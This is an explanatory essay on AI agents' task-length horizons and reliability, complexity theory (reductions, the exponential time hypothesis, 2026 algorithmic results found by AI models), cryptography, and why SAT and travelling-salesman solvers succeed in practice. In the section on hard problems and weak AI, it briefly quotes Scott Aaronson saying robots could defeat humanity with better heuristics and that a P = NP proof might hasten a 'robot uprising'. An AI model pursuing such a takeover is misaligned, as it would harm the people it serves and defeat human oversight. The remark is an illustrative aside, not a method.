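Recent systems do not closely follow the constant-failure-rate model. In METR's initial results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. The model implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures as 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, compared with the 44 minutes the model implies at 80%.

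Long tasks deviate in the opposite direction, with agents succeeding more often than a constant failure rate would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed the company's own research tasks. In October they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so they would have succeeded on about 21% of tasks that take four to eight hours. The paper's estimate was 35%. In March the rates were 23% for the shorter tasks and 13% for the longer ones, where a constant failure rate would give 5%.

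So success falls more gradually with task length than the model predicts, and agents with long horizons fail more often on short tasks. If the same pattern holds at a 27-hour horizon, the task length for 99% reliability is somewhere between a few seconds and three minutes, not 23 minutes. Nobody has measured that length. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

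The most likely reason for the poor fit is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. On tasks of roughly one and a half to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third and failed in all six on another third. If every task had carried the same risk per minute, the six runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3 to 7% of the tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. An agent's failures depend heavily on whether it can do that kind of task at all, so trying again helps less than the model implies.

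Failure rates are also higher outside the test suite. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks about 9 minutes long inside Google and 16 minutes long inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some gap is unsurprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. METR also times people who are new to the task, and they take longer than someone who already knows the project.

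### Splitting up long projects

METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, argues that most very long projects can be partly divided in the same way. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide, because each action depends on everything before it. A month of software work can be divided fairly well, and teams nearly always divide up projects that take years.

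Splitting a problem into independent parts can greatly reduce the work of solving it. Sixty yes-or-no decisions that all affect one another allow about 10¹⁸ combinations. If they fall into six separate groups of ten, a solver can settle each group by trying 1,024 combinations, or 6,144 in all. A seventh group of ten adds another 1,024 instead of multiplying the total.

Splitting a project also limits the damage from failures, provided someone can check the pieces. Under the constant-failure model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon has about a one in a thousand chance of completing a 270-hour project in a single run. If the project is split into ten 27-hour pieces and the agent retries each piece until it passes a reliable test, it finishes after 20 attempts on average. That doubles the work but makes success nearly certain. The calculation assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the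 first attempt, but GPT-5's results suggest that the agent would fail some pieces every time.

Cotra doubts that splitting a large project into smaller tasks will work completely, because people working on it benefit from understanding the whole project. It might take two months to divide six months of work cleanly enough for people who lack that understanding. But AI agents are cheap to run and can keep at tedious work, so they could do far more planning and record-keeping than a human team would tolerate.

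### Linear and exponential progress

Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on how it is measured. In the Elo system, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favour of the stronger player, counting a draw as half a win. The 242-point gain that went with tenfold computing power in chess therefore quadruples the odds against a fixed opponent. Thompson and colleagues also found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year, which is linear growth in Elo but exponential growth in the odds, by about 24% a year.

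The same progress flattens out when measured by the share of points won. A program that starts level with its opponent scores 50%. After one tenfold increase in computing power it scores 80%, after two 94%, and after three 98.5%. The score rises by less each time, but the ratio of points won to points lost still quadruples, so the smaller gains don't mean that computation has almost stopped helping.

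Time horizons behave similarly. Under the constant-failure model, an agent with a horizon of a little over three hours has a 0.4% chance of completing a 27-hour task. If its horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the next five doublings raise that chance to 6%, 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%. Progress on this task seems to be absent, then sudden, then slowing, although the hourly failure rate halves with each doubling.

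Even the estimated growth rate depends on which curve is fitted. If the failure rate is assumed to be constant, OpenAI's figures for March and October imply that the horizon on its research tasks doubled about every seven and a half months. A curve that declines as gradually as the figures do puts the 50% horizon at a little over half an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, which implies that it doubled every three to four months.

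Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can establish whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" without a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature. No such scale exists for AI capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that even hours of human work, a seemingly natural unit, are uneven. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for the AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

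The trend is fairly robust within METR's chosen unit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, an error that large shifts when systems reach a given horizon by only about four months. The choice of tasks affects the growth rate more. When METR enlarged and revised its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

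The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress accelerated on three of four measures. It found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, but WeirdML had too little early data to rule one out. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which AI companies have prioritized and where a computer can easily check answers during training. Progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

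## What complexity theory proves about hard problems

The growth rates in the previous section apply to particular methods, and someone may find better ones. Complexity theorists try to prove that for some problems no better method exists. They rarely succeed outright, so most of their results are conditional. These results show that a fast method for one problem would also give a fast method for another, which people have failed to find for decades.

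### Reductions

A reduction translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that a method for the second also solves the first. A standard example starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three options, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The reduction turns this into the dormitory problem from the first section, in which a dean has to fill a given number of places without admitting both students from any pair on a list.

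Each clause becomes three students, one for each option. The dean's list of incompatible pairs contains every two students from the same clause and every two whose options contradict each other, such as "x is true" and "x is false". The dormitory has as many places as the formula has clauses, so to fill it the dean must admit exactly one student from each clause. No two of these students contradict each other, so together they describe a setting that satisfies the whole formula. Conversely, a satisfying setting makes at least one option true in each clause, and admitting the student for one true option per clause fills every place. A formula with 100 clauses becomes a dormitory with 300 applicants and 100 places, and a computer can do the translation in a moment.

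A fast method for solving the dean's problem would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP. The reduction needs no assumptions, but it shows only that the dean's problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, and nobody has proved that 3-SAT is hard.

### What NP-hardness leaves open

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. This result no longer applies if a solver can leave some instances unsolved, give approximate answers or take more steps.

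Many instances of a hard problem may be easy. If the applicants stand in a line and each clashes only with the neighbours on either side, the dean can admit every other one. Small instances may also be easy even when large ones are hard. P ≠ NP would not rule out a program that settled every formula of up to a million variables in a second and slowed down only on larger ones. Nobody expects such a program, but ruling it out would take a separate proof about formulas of that size.

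Results about growth also ignore constant factors, which can be very large. The 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found in October 2026 beat all earlier ones, but only on large enough formulas. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated that Anthropic's algorithm, even after several improvements, becomes faster only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with 2.6 billion digits. Majdoddin also found that no algorithm built on the same plan could beat the earlier ones below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

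### Theorems and conjectures

P ≠ NP, still unproved in early December 2026, is too coarse for many purposes because it rules out polynomial growth without specifying how fast the number of steps must grow. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a sharper conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. It states that for some constant c above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in about 2^(cn) steps. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains that refuting it requires a fast enough algorithm for each c above zero, however small.

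The October algorithms do this with an exponent that is, apart from a constant, n × log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n but still outgrows n^0.99. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extended the result beyond 3-SAT. If a computer can check a proposed answer in t steps, it can find an answer, or establish that none exists, in a number of steps subexponential in t.

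This method gives a subexponential algorithm for the dormitory problem, but not for some similar problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a group of problems in which the chosen items must form a connected network. The natural way to write that requirement as a formula takes about n × log n variables instead of n, and the extra variables add more running time than the new algorithms save.

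Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recommend falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1990. It allows the exponent in the running time to grow slightly more slowly than n, but not as slowly as n^0.99 or n to any other fixed power below 1. They show that many results that relied on the exponential time hypothesis still hold with slightly weaker exponents. One is for the travelling salesman problem with n cities in d-dimensional space, where the exponent is about n^(1−1/d). For 10,000 cities, ignoring constants, the exponent is 100 in two dimensions, 464 in three and about 6,300 in twenty.

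All these conjectures concern worst cases. Average-case hardness is a stronger property, requiring every fast algorithm to fail on most instances generated by a specified random procedure. Nobody has derived it from P ≠ NP, so the hard instances of NP-hard problems could in principle be rare. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) includes the question of how often hard problems are hard in its list of the field's basic questions.

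### Approximate answers

Some NP-hard problems become easy when a nearly optimal answer is good enough. Suppose a removal firm wants to load boxes whose total weight comes as close as possible to a van's limit without exceeding it. This is the Subset Sum problem, and finding the exact optimum is NP-hard. But if the firm rounds the weights, there are far fewer possible totals, and a program can keep track of them all.

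According to *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), a program needs slightly fewer than n + (1/ε)² steps to get within a fraction ε of the best load, where n is the number of boxes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a thousand boxes, that is about 11,000 steps to come within 1% and a million to come within 0.1%. Ten times the precision takes at most about a hundred times as many steps.

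Other problems are hard even to approximate, and theorists prove this with reductions that create a gap. One example is satisfying as many clauses of a 3-SAT formula as possible. If each clause involves three different variables, setting the variables by coin tosses satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. Getting arbitrarily close to the maximum is hard, which follows from a theorem by Irit Dinur that gives a way to rewrite any formula as a somewhat longer one. The new formula is satisfiable if the original is; otherwise, every setting of its variables violates at least a fixed fraction of its clauses. An algorithm that always came closer to the maximum than that fraction could tell the two cases apart and so solve 3-SAT exactly.

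In the worst cases, even a poor approximation is too hard to compute. One example is the problem of choosing k people from a social network with as many friendships among them as possible. Pasin Manurangsi's work, as restated by Brunner and colleagues, implies that if the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a millionth of the maximum number of friendships once the network is large enough. This is true even if the network contains k people who are all friends with one another.

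### Shortcuts found in 2026

Until October 2026, many researchers believed that the textbook methods for two everyday problems were essentially the best possible. In 3SUM, the task is to determine whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. In all-pairs shortest paths, the task is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, such as junctions on a road map, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Nobody had lowered either exponent in decades.

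Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest paths. Ignoring constants, that saves 1.6% of the steps for 3SUM on a billion numbers and 0.7% for shortest paths on a network of a million points. Halving the steps would require about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for 3SUM and 10⁶⁰² points for shortest paths. But the new algorithms' constants are so large that they are slower than the old ones at any practical size.

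Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm, which multiplies matrices (rectangular grids of numbers) when only some entries of the result are needed. It follows a known recursive method but skips every branch that contributes only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. They simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm and worked out further consequences, and Claude checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean.

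Earlier researchers had reduced 3SUM and shortest paths to this kind of matrix task as evidence that the task was hard. When the task turned out to be easier than expected, the same reductions gave faster algorithms for dozens of problems at once, including comparing RNA structures. But a reduction transfers a speedup in only one direction. A faster 3SUM algorithm does not help decide whether any three of n points in the plane lie on a line, because that problem is at least as hard as 3SUM. It only removes the main reason for thinking that the problem has no faster algorithm.

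The exponential time hypothesis and three widely used conjectures fell in a single month, so decades of failed attempts are weaker evidence of hardness than they seemed. Ryan Williams of MIT had long doubted the exponential time hypothesis, according to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. Still, the three conjectures claimed that growth rates could not improve even slightly, and the improvements so far are slight. P ≠ NP is a weaker claim, so a saving of this kind would not refute it.

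### Shortcuts ruled out in 2026

The determinant and the permanent are two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. Both combine products that take one number from each row and each column, but the determinant subtracts some of the products while the permanent adds them all. A 13 by 13 grid has more than six billion of these products. Cancellations make it possible to compute the determinant of an n by n grid in roughly n³ steps, or about 2,200 for a 13 by 13 grid. The best known general methods for the permanent take more than 2ⁿ steps.

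In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that nobody can compute the permanent with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. This conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs by their models. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes Anthropic's paper, whose sole author is a version of Claude. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, the paper also covers a related quantity built from the round trips through a network, and its limits apply even to calculations that only approximate these formulas in an algebraic sense.

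A theorem rules out a polynomial shortcut for the permanent, but only in calculations that use arithmetic alone. Computers can also manipulate the individual digits of a number, so the theorem does not prove that P ≠ NP. It shows that the number of arithmetic steps grows faster than every polynomial, but such growth need not be exponential. And if all the numbers in the grid are positive or zero, a randomised method that Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found in 2001 estimates the permanent as closely as desired in polynomial time.

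Another result limits how fast matrices of any size can be multiplied. The textbook way to multiply two n by n matrices takes about n³ steps, and mathematicians had lowered the exponent to 2.371 by 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered it to 2.25, and in November it proved that no arithmetic method can go lower. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that any such method needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, compared with a trillion multiplications for the textbook method.

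The proof is a kind of reduction. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* explains that faster multiplication would make it possible to compress networks that check lists for repeated items. OpenAI's model showed that such networks cannot be that small. Along the way, it proved that checking a list of size n takes at least n × (log n)ᵃ logic gates, for some constant a above zero. OpenAI did not announce this step. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed it while reading the paper.

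Earlier bounds for comparable problems on general logic circuits had grown only in proportion to n. The usual plan for proving P ≠ NP requires a bound that outgrows every polynomial, so even the new bound is far too low. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, still felt after the November results that a proof might not be far off. Varun Kanade of Oxford expects that a proof will probably take new approaches, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*.

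### From hard problems to weak AI

Intractability results apply to every solver, as Adams stresses, so they cannot show that one solver is no better than another. A proof of P ≠ NP would establish a limit on human brains and computers alike, and both would still have to rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but come with no guarantee. Aaronson, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, observes that robots could defeat humanity without solving arbitrary NP problems. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people inherited from evolution. He adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but would not guarantee one.

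Hardness can even leave more room for skill. When close approximations are easy to compute, as with the removal van, any competent solver gets within a fraction of a percent of the best answer, so a brilliant one can gain almost nothing more. Answers can differ greatly in quality when no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation, as with the group of friends. If the instances people care about have regularities that only some solvers can exploit, those solvers may do far better than the rest.

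Adams's argument is strongest for problems where nobody can exploit such regularities and an almost-correct answer is useless. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026) that AI and other advances were delivering most of the benefits of P = NP while cryptographic codes remained unbreakable.

### Cryptography

Cryptographers, unlike planners, can choose problems because they are hard. In the simplest case, a computer picks a key of 128 random bits. An attacker who tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and a key with 127 correct bits is normally no more useful than a random guess. Attackers whose capability grew fourfold a year could search keys only two bits longer each year, like the solver in the previous section. A defender who uses AES, the standard cipher, can switch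 from 128-bit to 256-bit keys immediately, with about 40% more computation.

This protection rests on experience rather than proof. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that ciphers are secure, because it would cover only worst cases. The one-time pad is provably secure, but its key must be as long as the message and can be used only once. The widely used RSA system relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Nobody has proved that this problem is NP-hard. Ordinary computers can already solve it in subexponential time, so a 2,048-bit RSA key gives only about as much protection as a 112-bit key that attackers have to guess. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994.

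Many of the proposed replacements rely on lattices, regular arrangements of points in hundreds of dimensions. One basic task is to find the lattice point closest to a given position. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists a proof that in n dimensions it is hard even to find a lattice point within n^(1/400) times the smallest distance. In a thousand dimensions that factor is only 1.017. Lattice ciphers also need much rougher approximations to be hard to find, and they need this to hold on random instances, which no NP-hardness proof guarantees.

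In early December 2026, US security agencies issued a statement on recent cryptographic advances. Thezvi reports in *AI #197* that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined the government in urging a rapid move to ciphers that can withstand quantum computers.

Attackers can also bypass a cipher, as Branwen argued in the Reddit debate. A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* expects that even a superintelligence could not break some ciphers, but doubts that this would limit it much in practice. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists methods used by the US National Security Agency, which Edward Snowden's leaks revealed. Its staff intercepted computers in the post and planted hardware in them, tapped private cables that carried companies' unencrypted data between data centres, and obtained keys through legal orders or break-ins. They also stored encrypted messages in the hope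 of reading them later, and reused large calculations against many targets that relied on the same numbers. Longer keys and fresh numbers help against the last two methods, but not against the others.

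## Why many hard problems are solved in practice

Most NP-hard problems that arise in practice, unlike ciphers, have patterns that a solver can exploit. Chip makers, software testers and delivery firms solve such problems every day, sometimes with millions of variables. This is consistent with NP-hardness, which doesn't identify which instances will be easy.

### A satisfiability solver at work

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, generalizes 3-SAT by allowing a condition to have any number of options. A solver decides whether all the conditions can hold at once. Chip makers use SAT to compare two circuits that should do the same job. They write conditions that can all hold only if some input makes the circuits' outputs differ. If a solver proves that the conditions can't all hold, the circuits are equivalent.

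Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. Aalto University's *Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) SAT solvers* divides it into four repeated steps: guess a value for one variable, work out what the guess forces, learn a new condition from any contradiction, and jump back to an earlier guess. The following example adapts five clauses from a lecture at TUM, the Technical University of Munich. The party host from the first section has thirty possible guests and these conditions:

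1. If Ada and Dan come, Eve must come.
2. If Ada and Eve come, Finn must come.
3. If Ada and Finn come, Gus must come.
4. Ada, Eve and Gus must not all come.
5. At least one of Ada, Dan and Finn must come.

The solver guesses that Ada comes, that Ben and Cora stay away, and that Dan comes. With Dan coming, condition 1 requires Eve to come, condition 2 requires Finn and condition 3 requires Gus, which violates condition 4.

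The solver then traces the conflict back. Gus is on the list only because Ada and Finn are, and Finn only because Ada and Eve are. So Ada and Eve together are enough to cause the clash, and the solver adds a sixth condition that they must not both come. It cancels its guesses about Dan, Cora and Ben, leaving only its decision about Ada. Condition 6 now keeps Eve away, and condition 1 therefore keeps Dan away. If Finn stays away too, every condition holds, and the other 26 guests can come or not.

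Both Ada and Eve appear on a quarter of all possible guest lists. With thirty guests, the sixth condition excludes 2²⁸ lists, about 268 million, and the solver found it after examining only part of one list. In general, a learned condition that mentions k of n variables excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ candidates. It also stops the solver from repeating a mistake. A solver that only backtracked could reverse its guess about Cora, guess Dan again and hit the same clash. With twenty irrelevant guests between Ada and Dan, it could hit that clash about a million times.

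If no solution exists, the solver eventually learns conditions that contradict each other even when it has made no guesses. The list of learned conditions is a proof, which a separate program can check. In the 2025 SAT Competition, an annual contest between solvers, entrants had to supply such proofs. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, report that the winner of the main track solved 327 of 400 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for each.

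More hardware helped only a little in the 2026 contest. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), the best program for a single processor core solved 276 formulas in up to 5,000 seconds each. Another program solved 300 on 32 cores in up to 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores in up to 200 seconds each. The 800-core runs could use five times as much processor time as the 32-core runs but solved only one more formula. However, they had a fifth of the time limit, and parallel cores duplicate some of each other's work.

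### What makes a formula easy

Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman suggested that fixing a few key variables might make the rest of a formula easy to solve. They called such a set of variables a backdoor. The remaining problem belongs to an easy class, such as formulas with only two options per condition, which a computer can solve in time proportional to their length. If a formula with a million variables has a backdoor of 20, a solver needs to try only 2²⁰ settings, about a million, and solve an easy problem for each.

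Backdoors would also explain why the same solver, making different random guesses, can solve a formula in seconds on one run and take hours on the next. A lucky run fixes the key variables early. Solvers therefore restart often, keeping the conditions they have learned.

The evidence for small backdoors has weakened. *Strong Backdoors to Bounded Treewidth SAT* (2012) stated that real-world formulas tend to have them. But *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) reviews studies in which industrial formulas often had large backdoors, and backdoor size was only weakly related to the solver's running time. A small backdoor also has to be found before it can be used.

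A second explanation is that the variables interact only locally, like the dormitory applicants who clash only with their neighbours in a line. A solver can work along the line and store only the information that affects the next person. Treewidth measures how close a formula is to this structure, and is low for chains and trees and high for dense tangles. For formulas of low treewidth, the work provably grows exponentially with the treewidth but only polynomially with the number of variables. However, this result doesn't cover many of the formulas that solvers handle well. For example, the formulas engineers use to check whether a design can reach a faulty state within a given number of steps typically have high treewidth, but solvers still handle them easily.

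Industrial formulas also tend to have community structure, meaning that their variables form clusters with many conditions inside each cluster and few between clusters. Carlos Ansótegui and colleagues found this in most of the industrial formulas they examined. They made a solver faster, especially on formulas with solutions, by first having it learn conditions that connect pairs of clusters. Several studies have found that solvers do better on more clustered formulas. But other researchers have constructed strongly clustered formulas that are hard, so clustering alone cannot explain why solvers succeed on industrial ones.

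For circuit formulas, Singh and colleagues propose replacing width with what they call a proofdoor, which divides the formula into chunks and carries only a short summary from each chunk to the next. They prove that if the chunks are simple enough and the summaries short enough, a proof of polynomial length exists, and that an idealised solver can find it. These conditions hold for formulas that check whether a circuit computes x + y and y + x identically for floating-point numbers, the format computers use for decimals, even though these formulas have large width.

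The division has to be good. For some arithmetic circuits, Singh and colleagues show that one natural division needs exponentially long summaries while another needs only short ones. Their idealised solver also makes the right guesses, which a real one may not. They also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every family of formulas, whether its members have proofs of polynomial length, so there may be no complete test for which formulas are easy.

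### Why formulas of equal size differ

A program makes a random formula by picking three variables for each condition and randomly choosing whether each should be true or false, rather than by encoding a real problem such as a circuit or timetable. The difficulty depends heavily on the ratio of conditions to variables. With 300 variables and 600 conditions, there are so many solutions that a solver seldom goes wrong. With 3,000 conditions, there is almost certainly no solution, and most guesses soon lead to a contradiction. The hardest formulas lie in between, near 4.27 conditions per variable, where about half have a solution and a wrong guess may not cause a contradiction until the solver has made many more guesses.

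Counting the average number of solutions gives the wrong location for this peak. A random condition rules out one in eight settings of the variables, so formulas with n variables and m conditions have 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. This average falls to one at 5.19 conditions per variable. At 4.27 conditions per variable, formulas with 300 variables have about 10¹⁶ solutions on average, yet about half of them have none. A minority of formulas with enormous numbers of solutions raise the average.

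The ratio of clauses to variables is a poor guide to difficulty outside random formulas. Singh and colleagues report that it is largely unrelated to how hard industrial formulas are to solve. A solver may finish a million-variable formula for checking a chip design in minutes but fail on a thousand-variable random formula at the ratio where random formulas are hardest.

Difficulty also depends on how well the solver's method suits the formula. Suppose a host has 21 guests and 20 chairs, and wants each guest to have their own chair. This problem can be written with only 420 yes-or-no variables and 4,221 conditions, and it is obviously impossible because there are more guests than chairs. But a conflict-driven solver combines conditions in a way that cannot express counting compactly, so the length of its proof grows exponentially with the number of chairs. This example, usually described with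 pigeons and holes, is a standard case in which theory correctly predicts that solvers will fail.

Conditions of the form "an odd number of these guests must come" can cause similar trouble. Conflict-driven solvers may need exponentially long proofs for them. The school method of eliminating unknowns from simultaneous equations solves them in polynomial time, but it doesn't work for most other conditions. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) note in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* that in every SAT Competition so far, choosing the fastest entrant separately for each formula would have beaten the overall winner.

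### Solvers written by AI

Language models have begun to improve solvers, though the first attempts changed only small parts of them. In AutoSAT, Yiwen Sun and co-workers used a language model to rewrite a few of a solver's rules of thumb. The modified solver beat MiniSat, an older solver, on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, but beat the stronger Kissat on only 4.

In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents control of a solver's entire code. Over 70 rounds, the agents planned changes, made them and tested the result on formulas from the 2024 competition. Most of the gains came early. Automatic checks rejected 24 versions that crashed, gave invalid answers or proofs, or had become much slower. The agents' three best solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 2025 formulas, which the agents had not seen, while the official winner solved 334 on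 the same machines. According to Green and colleagues, the winner's makers had also used a language model, although Yu and colleagues present the result as a victory over human design.

Green and colleagues had an AI agent write a separate solver for each of 189 families of formulas, each from a single source. The agent worked from 80% of each family, and the researchers tested its solver on the rest. On average, a solver cost $37 and took an hour and a half to produce. The new solvers were on average 12 times as fast as the best of four past competition winners on each family, or 5 times as fast including the time to check their answers. They matched or beat the best past winner on 64% of the families.

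If each added variable doubles the work, a fivefold speedup allows only two or three more variables. Some of the new solvers went further and changed how the work grows. For example, one family of formulas encodes whether a given number of rooks can fit on a chessboard without attacking each other. The agent recognised the chessboard problem in the formulas and wrote a solver that shows there are more rooks than rows. This is the same counting argument as with the guests and chairs, and it takes hardly any work.

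Green and colleagues also built a general solver from over a hundred prototypes, and report that it won the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition. That track apparently ranked solvers on formulas that have solutions, since SAtRes names another program as winner of the main track. The competition had separate categories for AI-generated solvers. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) calls for tests on more varied formulas, because a solver tuned to one collection may do worse on others.

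### Travelling-salesman records

In 1954, the largest travelling-salesman problem solved exactly had 49 cities. According to a list kept by the University of Waterloo, the record reached 2,392 cities in 1987 and 85,900 in 2006, the last for a chip-design problem from Bell Laboratories. The record doubled about every five years between 1954 and 2006, which would have been impossible if each extra city had doubled the work.

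A solver must find a short tour and prove that no shorter one exists. The proof starts from an easier problem in which a road can count as partly used, for example with half a trip along each branch of a fork. The shortest fractional answer is never longer than the shortest real tour, so its length is a lower bound. The solver then raises this bound by adding rules that every real tour obeys. When adding rules no longer helps, the solver splits the problem, say into tours that use a certain road and tours that do not. If the lower bound for one part exceeds the length of a tour already found, the solver can discard that part without examining any of its tours.

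In 2025, William Cook and three colleagues used this approach to find the shortest walk around 81,998 bars in South Korea. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives the number of possible tours as about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. It also quotes a Washington Post claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. Bellman's 1962 method would find that route in about two seconds.

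The Korean tour is the largest solved with distances from a road map. University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* compares it with earlier ones:

| Stops | Year solved | Subproblems after splitting | Total processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years |
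| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years |

The largest problem needed by far the fewest subproblems. Cook's team had spent longer raising the lower bound before splitting the problem, and tried 16 ways of making each split before choosing one. But they wonder whether they were "just lucky", because they cannot do enough runs to find out.

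Almost all the effort went into the proof. Keld Helsgaun, who specialises in finding short tours, received the Korean data in December 2024 and had a tour within 0.09% of the optimum after an hour. The next day he found one that turned out to be optimal, though confirming this took until March. A Swedish tour of 24,978 places took longer to confirm. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts that Helsgaun found it in March 2003, and that within three months researchers had proved no tour could be even 0.01% shorter. Proving it optimal took until May 2004. The best known tour of 1,904,711 places around the world has still not been proved optimal, but it is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest, according to the University of Waterloo.

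A delivery firm would not care about differences this small, because traffic changes its travel times by much more. The proof is useful to the firm mainly because it guarantees that further searching is pointless, and a lower bound within 1% of the solution already shows that searching could improve it by only about 1%.

### Smoothed analysis

The fractional version of the travelling-salesman problem is a linear program, which means finding the best value of a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Linear programming is not NP-hard, and some algorithms solve every instance in polynomial time. But all the standard software includes the simplex method, which dates from the late 1940s and is extremely slow in the worst case.

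The limits in a linear program define a region with flat sides, and one of its corners is optimal if an optimum exists and the region has corners. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, improving the solution as it goes. In practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables and limits. In 1972, however, Victor Klee and George Minty described a slightly squashed cube on which a common version of the method visits every corner. The cube has 2ᵈ corners in d dimensions, or about 10¹⁵ for d = 50.

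Spielman and Teng (2001) offered an explanation in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*. Suppose an adversary picks the worst possible linear program, and then a little random noise changes every number in it. Spielman and Teng proved that the average number of steps the simplex method then needs is polynomial in the number of variables d, the number of constraints n and 1/σ, where σ is the typical size of the noise. So small random changes are enough to destroy the bad cases.

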